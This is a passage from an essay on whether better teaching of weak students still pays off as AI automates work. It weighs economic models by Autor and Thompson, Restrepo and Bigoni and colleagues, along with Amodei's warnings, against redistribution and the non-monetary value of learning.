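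By this argument, when AI takes over the expert tasks, more jobs become open to a weak student, but they pay less. For example, an AI that helps with diagnosis could let nurses do work that only doctors do now, though this may cut doctors' pay. When AI takes over the simple tasks, the remaining jobs pay better but are harder to get, so the student needs more teaching than before. Better tutoring is worth most in the second case, if it can teach the student enough to qualify.

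The argument depends on AI leaving some tasks to people. Autor and Thompson expect it to do so for some time, and are confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's. They also expect new kinds of expertise to appear, as they have before. About 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But they add that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not the ones who lost out. They are also less sure about 2040 and 2050. They think teams of people and machines may sometimes be only a step towards full automation, as happened in chess, and that customer service may be going the same way.

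Automation can also remove the tasks on which beginners learn. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers learn by doing entry-level tasks and later become managers. Cheaper AI can lead firms to automate the tasks that junior staff would have learned from, or lead managers to create new work that juniors can learn on. If on-the-job learning is important enough, the economy can settle into either a good state or a bad one, and cheaper AI improves the first and worsens the second. In the bad state, firms automate nearly all entry-level work and few people acquire senior skills. No single firm has a reason to prevent this, because trained workers can leave for a competitor. The model's solution is to tax profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise the creation of new ones.

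Slow learners would lose more than others if entry-level work disappeared, because they need more practice to learn the same skill. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships and similar schemes to replace the missing experience. Tutoring software could supply some of the practice, as the Navy's course did, but learners would have to pay for it or find someone who would.

### Wages when computing power can replace a worker

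The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled what happens to wages if AI can do any human work, given enough computing power. According to Lichtenberg, the model assumes that computing power stays scarce and that an employer compares the cost of a worker with the cost of the computing needed to replace them. The principle can be written as

*highest wage for a job = computing power needed to do it × price of computing power*

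Suppose, with invented prices, that AI needs $3 of computing to do an hour of data entry and $8 to do an hour of bookkeeping. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $8 an hour. Learning bookkeeping is worth up to $5 an hour to a data-entry clerk, whether it takes 50 hours or 500. In this model, a skill's price no longer depends on how hard it was to learn. A skill that took a weak student years to learn could pay almost nothing if AI can do the same work cheaply.

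Restrepo separates work that economic growth depends on, such as producing energy, from work the economy could grow without, such as hospitality and live performance. He expects AI to take over all of the first kind and leave much of the second to people, because computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. But wages would stop rising with the economy, and workers' share of total income would fall towards zero. Most income would go to the owners of computing power.

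He also concludes that workers as a group would not be poorer, since they could go on producing as they did before AI. But average pay can rise while many people's pay falls, and he expects inequality to rise sharply if AI's abilities improve in sudden jumps. His conclusion would no longer hold if the owners of AI outbid workers for the land and energy they need to produce as before.

The table compares what the models imply about teaching a weak student more.

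| Model | Main assumption | When extra skill pays |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and Thompson, gradual automation | AI takes over some tasks in a job and leaves others to people | When the tasks left over need expertise |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | People learn a job by doing its entry-level tasks | When firms leave beginners enough work to learn on |
| Restrepo | Computing power can replace any worker, but is scarce | Up to the cost of the computing that would replace the skill |
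| Autor and Thompson, full automation | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Never, in wages |

### Whether AI levels people or sorts them

Most of these models deal with skills and tasks, and barely address whether AI will favour people who learn quickly. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier*, compare a crane, which lets a weak person lift nearly as much as a strong one, with a hammer, which is more effective in strong hands. AI could likewise make differences in cognitive ability matter less or more.

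Their best evidence comes from computers and the internet. A British study by three of them followed white people born in the UK between 1940 and 1984. As computers spread, graduates became more productive relative to people who had left education after school. But among people with the same education, the gap between high and low scorers on ability tests narrowed. Lifetime earnings rose most for graduates in the bottom third for ability and fell slightly for the others, so a degree became more valuable to low-ability people and less valuable to high-ability ones.

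This supports educating weak students further, but not strongly. They acknowledge that much else changed in Britain over those decades. People who get a degree despite low test scores may also be unusually determined, and many students judged unteachable are a long way from university. They also warn that AI may affect people differently than computers did. So far, most studies of AI at work have found that it helps weaker workers more, but one study of chess players found that it helped stronger players more.

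Bigoni and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people use AI under tight time limits and others have as long as they like. They expect high-ability people to gain more under time pressure, because it takes time and skill to ask good questions and check the answers. Without time limits, lower-ability people might catch up. If the researchers are right, a slow but careful worker could do well with AI in a job that allows enough time, though many employers won't give workers that long.

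The economist Glenn Loury (2026) considers the same question in an essay for UnHerd. AI might make clever people more productive, as recordings made the best singers far richer than the next best. Or it might help people who reason poorly as glasses help people who see poorly, so that weak reasoning no longer keeps them out of most jobs. Loury expects the first effect to dominate for the next few years and inequality to grow. But he thinks the outcome depends on who gets the chance to develop the judgement that using AI well requires, such as knowing when to reject a polished but unsound financial report. Children from stable homes and good schools are more likely to get that chance.

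His comparison with glasses has a weakness, because an AI that can correct a worker's reasoning may be able to do the job without the worker, whereas glasses are useless without someone to wear them.

Amodei's essay is more pessimistic about the prospects of people with low ability. He describes AI advancing "from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top", from the level of a mediocre programmer to that of a very strong one, and he sees the same starting to happen in office work. Earlier machines replaced people with particular skills, who could retrain. He thinks AI may instead replace people of "lower intellectual ability (which is harder to change)", who could become an unemployed or very badly paid underclass. He does not know where they would go. He presents this as a risk, not a certainty.

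The claim rests on two assumptions, one of which is that AI overtakes the least able people first. Autor and Thompson point out that machines have not always replaced the least skilled workers first. The factories of the Industrial Revolution ruined skilled weavers first and employed unskilled people to tend the machines. In Restrepo's model, too, people keep much ordinary work because it is not worth automating. Freelance projects and programming are mostly graduate work, so AI's progress there does not show that it will replace cleaners before accountants.

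The other assumption is that low ability is hard to change. Studies of twins, schooling and tutoring broadly support this. Weak students can improve substantially, but usually slowly. How fast they would have to improve depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI overtakes the worker at the 10th percentile this year and the average worker four years from now. To stay ahead, a worker who starts at the 10th percentile would have to gain 1.28 SD in four years, or 0.32 SD a year. Participants in Chicago gained 0.28 SD from a year of daily tutoring, and part of that gain faded. The four-year gap is hypothetical, but Amodei forecasts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

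Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amodei had turned to a much more hopeful idea, the Jevons paradox. Applied to work, it means that when machines do 90 per cent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent, and demand for them may grow. But he had already described this stage in his January essay, using the history of farming, and argued that it ends when machines do almost everything. Farm workers then moved to factories. He doubts that people will have somewhere similar to go this time, because AI will be good at the new jobs too.

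### Training people or sharing the money

The two broad responses to this are to train people for better work and to give them an income whatever their skills. Freddie deBoer, who thinks that students' ranks hardly change during school, supports the second. *The Cult of Smart* (2020) argues that lacking academic talent does not make people deserve poverty, and that society should redistribute money directly instead of asking schools to make people equal.

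A major advantage of this position is that it doesn't depend on the evidence about tutoring. Weak students who can learn far more than they do now still need money while they learn, and they need it even more if AI makes their new skills worthless. The position also avoids the problem that giving everyone a good tutor may not change how job applicants rank against each other.

The main weakness of a universal basic income is political. It would need the support of every new government. Autor and Thompson observe that American law treats working-age adults without jobs harshly, while workers can make claims on society because voters think they contribute. They prefer to give everyone a share in productive assets from birth, so that people own part of the machines that replace them. Restrepo similarly suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

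Amodei also wants redistribution, mainly through progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies. He asks employers to reassign staff instead of dismissing them, and wealthy people to give more away. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, considers the remedies more valuable than the warnings. Amodei thinks they will only delay the problem, because he expects AI to be able to do everything eventually. His remedies include almost no training, which is consistent with his view that ability is hard to change.

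The case for training is strongest for people who will work in the next few years. A programme that raises earnings by 12 to 34 per cent within a year or two pays for itself long before 2040. The trades need people now, and most require basic reading and arithmetic. Work also gives people some bargaining power, which they would lose if they lived entirely on payments that others control.

The economic case for better teaching is weaker for young children. A seven-year-old who is behind in 2026 will turn 18 in 2037, and Autor and Thompson do not claim to foresee the labour market of that time. It would be reckless to rely on schooling alone to secure that child's income. Most of that security has to come from redistribution, which can be funded without first settling whether the child is teachable.

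### What learning is worth apart from pay

Better teaching can be worthwhile even if it does not lead to a job. People who write about AI and work often treat pay and purpose as separate matters. Restrepo says that work gave people "the sense that they would be missed", and that this sense would disappear along with work's economic importance. Jacobs cites surveys in which half or more of workers say they would keep working even if they did not need the money. Autor and Thompson count the loss of purpose, community and esteem as a separate problem that an income would not solve.

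Amodei thinks the problem of finding meaning when AI can do the same work can be solved. He argues that people do not need to be the best in the world at something to find it meaningful, and that society should separate a person's worth from what they produce. By that standard, learning to read a novel or follow a proof keeps its value even if a machine can do it faster. People still play chess, although no human has been able to beat the best programs for years.

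This distinction affects what schools should test. Bigoni and colleagues argue that schools should assess students working with AI, because employers want people who can use it well. That makes sense for predicting someone's productivity at work. It makes less sense for a student judged unteachable, because a good answer produced with AI would not show whether the student had learned anything. A person who can read a tenancy agreement without help can also notice when an AI has summarised it wrongly, and does not have to trust whoever supplies the AI.

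The law never made a child's schooling depend on what the child would earn. Under the 1971 agreement, Pennsylvania had to teach even the few children expected to learn only some self-care.
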